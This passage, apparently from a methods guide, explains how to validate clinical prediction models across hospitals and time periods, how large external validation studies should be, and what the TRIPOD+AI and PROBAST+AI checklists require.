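*Developing clinical prediction models*, a step-by-step guide, cites HIV models that researchers tested by leaving out Côte d'Ivoire, South Africa and Malawi in turn. With three results, the t-value in the formula is 12.7, so a prediction interval would usually be too wide to be useful. *Prediction of incident atrial fibrillation in community-based electronic health records* notes that the formula's intervals often have poor coverage when there are few studies or the studies differ in size, and uses Bayesian methods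 instead. It also converts AUCs to the log-odds scale before combining them, which keeps intervals from going above 1. The standard calculation treats the results as independent, although any two of the five models share three of their four training hospitals.

A prediction interval applies only to hospitals like those in the study. Wynants, Kent and colleagues (2019), in *Untapped potential of multicenter studies*, point out that participating hospitals may have an academic interest in the disease or specialise in it. If all of them are specialist centres, leaving out one hospital at a time does not test the model in general hospitals, whose patients may be different.

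Shared data collection can hide differences too. Parsons and colleagues merged each hospital's own codes for wards and admission sources into common categories before training the model. This made the model easier to transfer, but another hospital would have to match its codes to the same categories, and the reported results do not include any matching errors it might make.

Finally, as in ordinary cross-validation, the analyst discards the models that were tested. The final model has learned from every hospital in the dataset, so testing it independently requires data from other hospitals. Berg, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Generalisable prediction models for outcomes after lumbar spinal stenosis surgery*, used 31,908 Norwegian operations to predict whether patients would have an acceptable level of disability a year after back surgery. Their folds were four health regions and a group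 of private hospitals, and the pooled AUC was 0.75 (95% interval 0.74 to 0.76). They then tested the final model, without refitting it, in two other countries. The AUC was 0.78 on 30,700 operations in Sweden and 0.76 on 4,063 in Denmark.

In this case, the folds were a good guide to performance abroad. The Swedish result was outside the pooled 95% interval, but that interval describes the average region, not a new country. The test was fairly easy, because the three Scandinavian registries collect their data in much the same way. The larger calibration problem was within Norway. In private hospitals, where more patients did well, patients with a predicted 60% chance of doing well had an actual chance of nearly 70%.

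### Using periods as folds

Periods can also serve as folds, but their order matters. If an analyst leaves out 2019 and trains on 2018, 2020 and 2021, the model learns from patients treated after those it is tested on, which could not happen in real use.

A single split by date avoids this but creates another problem. If the developers train on the older patients, the published model reflects outdated care. If they train on the newer patients, they can test only how well the model would have worked in the past. Collins and colleagues therefore advise against splitting by date when developing a model. They prefer to use all the data, and mention that developers could estimate the predictors' effects from every year but the baseline risk from only the most recent years.

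A team can still check for drift before it trains the final model. It could train on data up to 2018 and test on 2019, then train on data up to 2019 and test on 2020, and so on. It should plot the results by year, not just average them. A random-effects meta-analysis treats the periods as interchangeable, which is wrong if performance steadily worsens, as the calibration of EuroSCORE did.

### When is a separate external study needed, and how large should it be?

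Collins and colleagues accept that a model may not need immediate external validation if its development data were large and representative of the patients it is meant for, and its internal validation was sound. Most models, including the one in the invented study, do not meet these conditions. Collins and colleagues recommend a separate external validation study after development, in each population where doctors intend to use the model.

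Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) gave an older rule for the size of such a study in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*. After testing six published models on samples of different sizes, they recommended at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. At an AUC of 0.82 and an outcome rate of 20%, these numbers would give 95% intervals for the AUC of about ±0.05 and ±0.04.

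Estimating calibration precisely usually takes more patients than estimating the AUC. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) found sample size calculations based on simulation more reliable than rules of thumb, and *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) explains how to calculate the size for a particular model. Van de Meent and colleagues calculated that their model would need 352 patients for a precise AUC but 1,816, about 570 of them with the outcome, for a precise calibration slope. Each of their six hospitals had fewer than a quarter of the 1,816. Berg and colleagues needed at least 2,340 operations, 1,100 of them with the outcome.

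De Winkel and colleagues suggest that teams without data from many sites run several smaller validations, each in a different kind of setting, because even a very large study at one hospital covers only one setting.

### What TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI ask for

TRIPOD+AI is a reporting guideline for studies that develop or test prediction models. Its *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) asks authors to:

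- justify the sample size separately for development and for evaluation;
- explain how they divided the data, and confirm that no information leaked between the parts;
- say whether they repeated every step of model building, including tuning, during internal validation;
- describe any methods they used to check the stability of the chosen predictors, the performance and the individual predictions;
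- describe whether and how they measured differences in performance between hospitals, countries or other clusters.

These are reporting requirements, so a team could meet the last two by stating that it did not check. Still, reporting this information would be an improvement. Wynants and colleagues reviewed 50 multicentre studies of cardiovascular models and found that 39 ignored differences between centres in their analysis. Only nine gave the number of patients at each centre, which readers need to separate sampling error from real differences between centres.

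PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging the quality of studies that develop or evaluate prediction models. It has 16 questions on model development and 18 on model evaluation, covering the patients and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that used the tool, the analysis questions deal with sample size, validation strategy, missing data, leakage and overfitting. Moons and colleagues define internal validation as any splitting or resampling of the development data. By that definition, leaving out whole hospitals is still internal validation, and authors should not present it as external.
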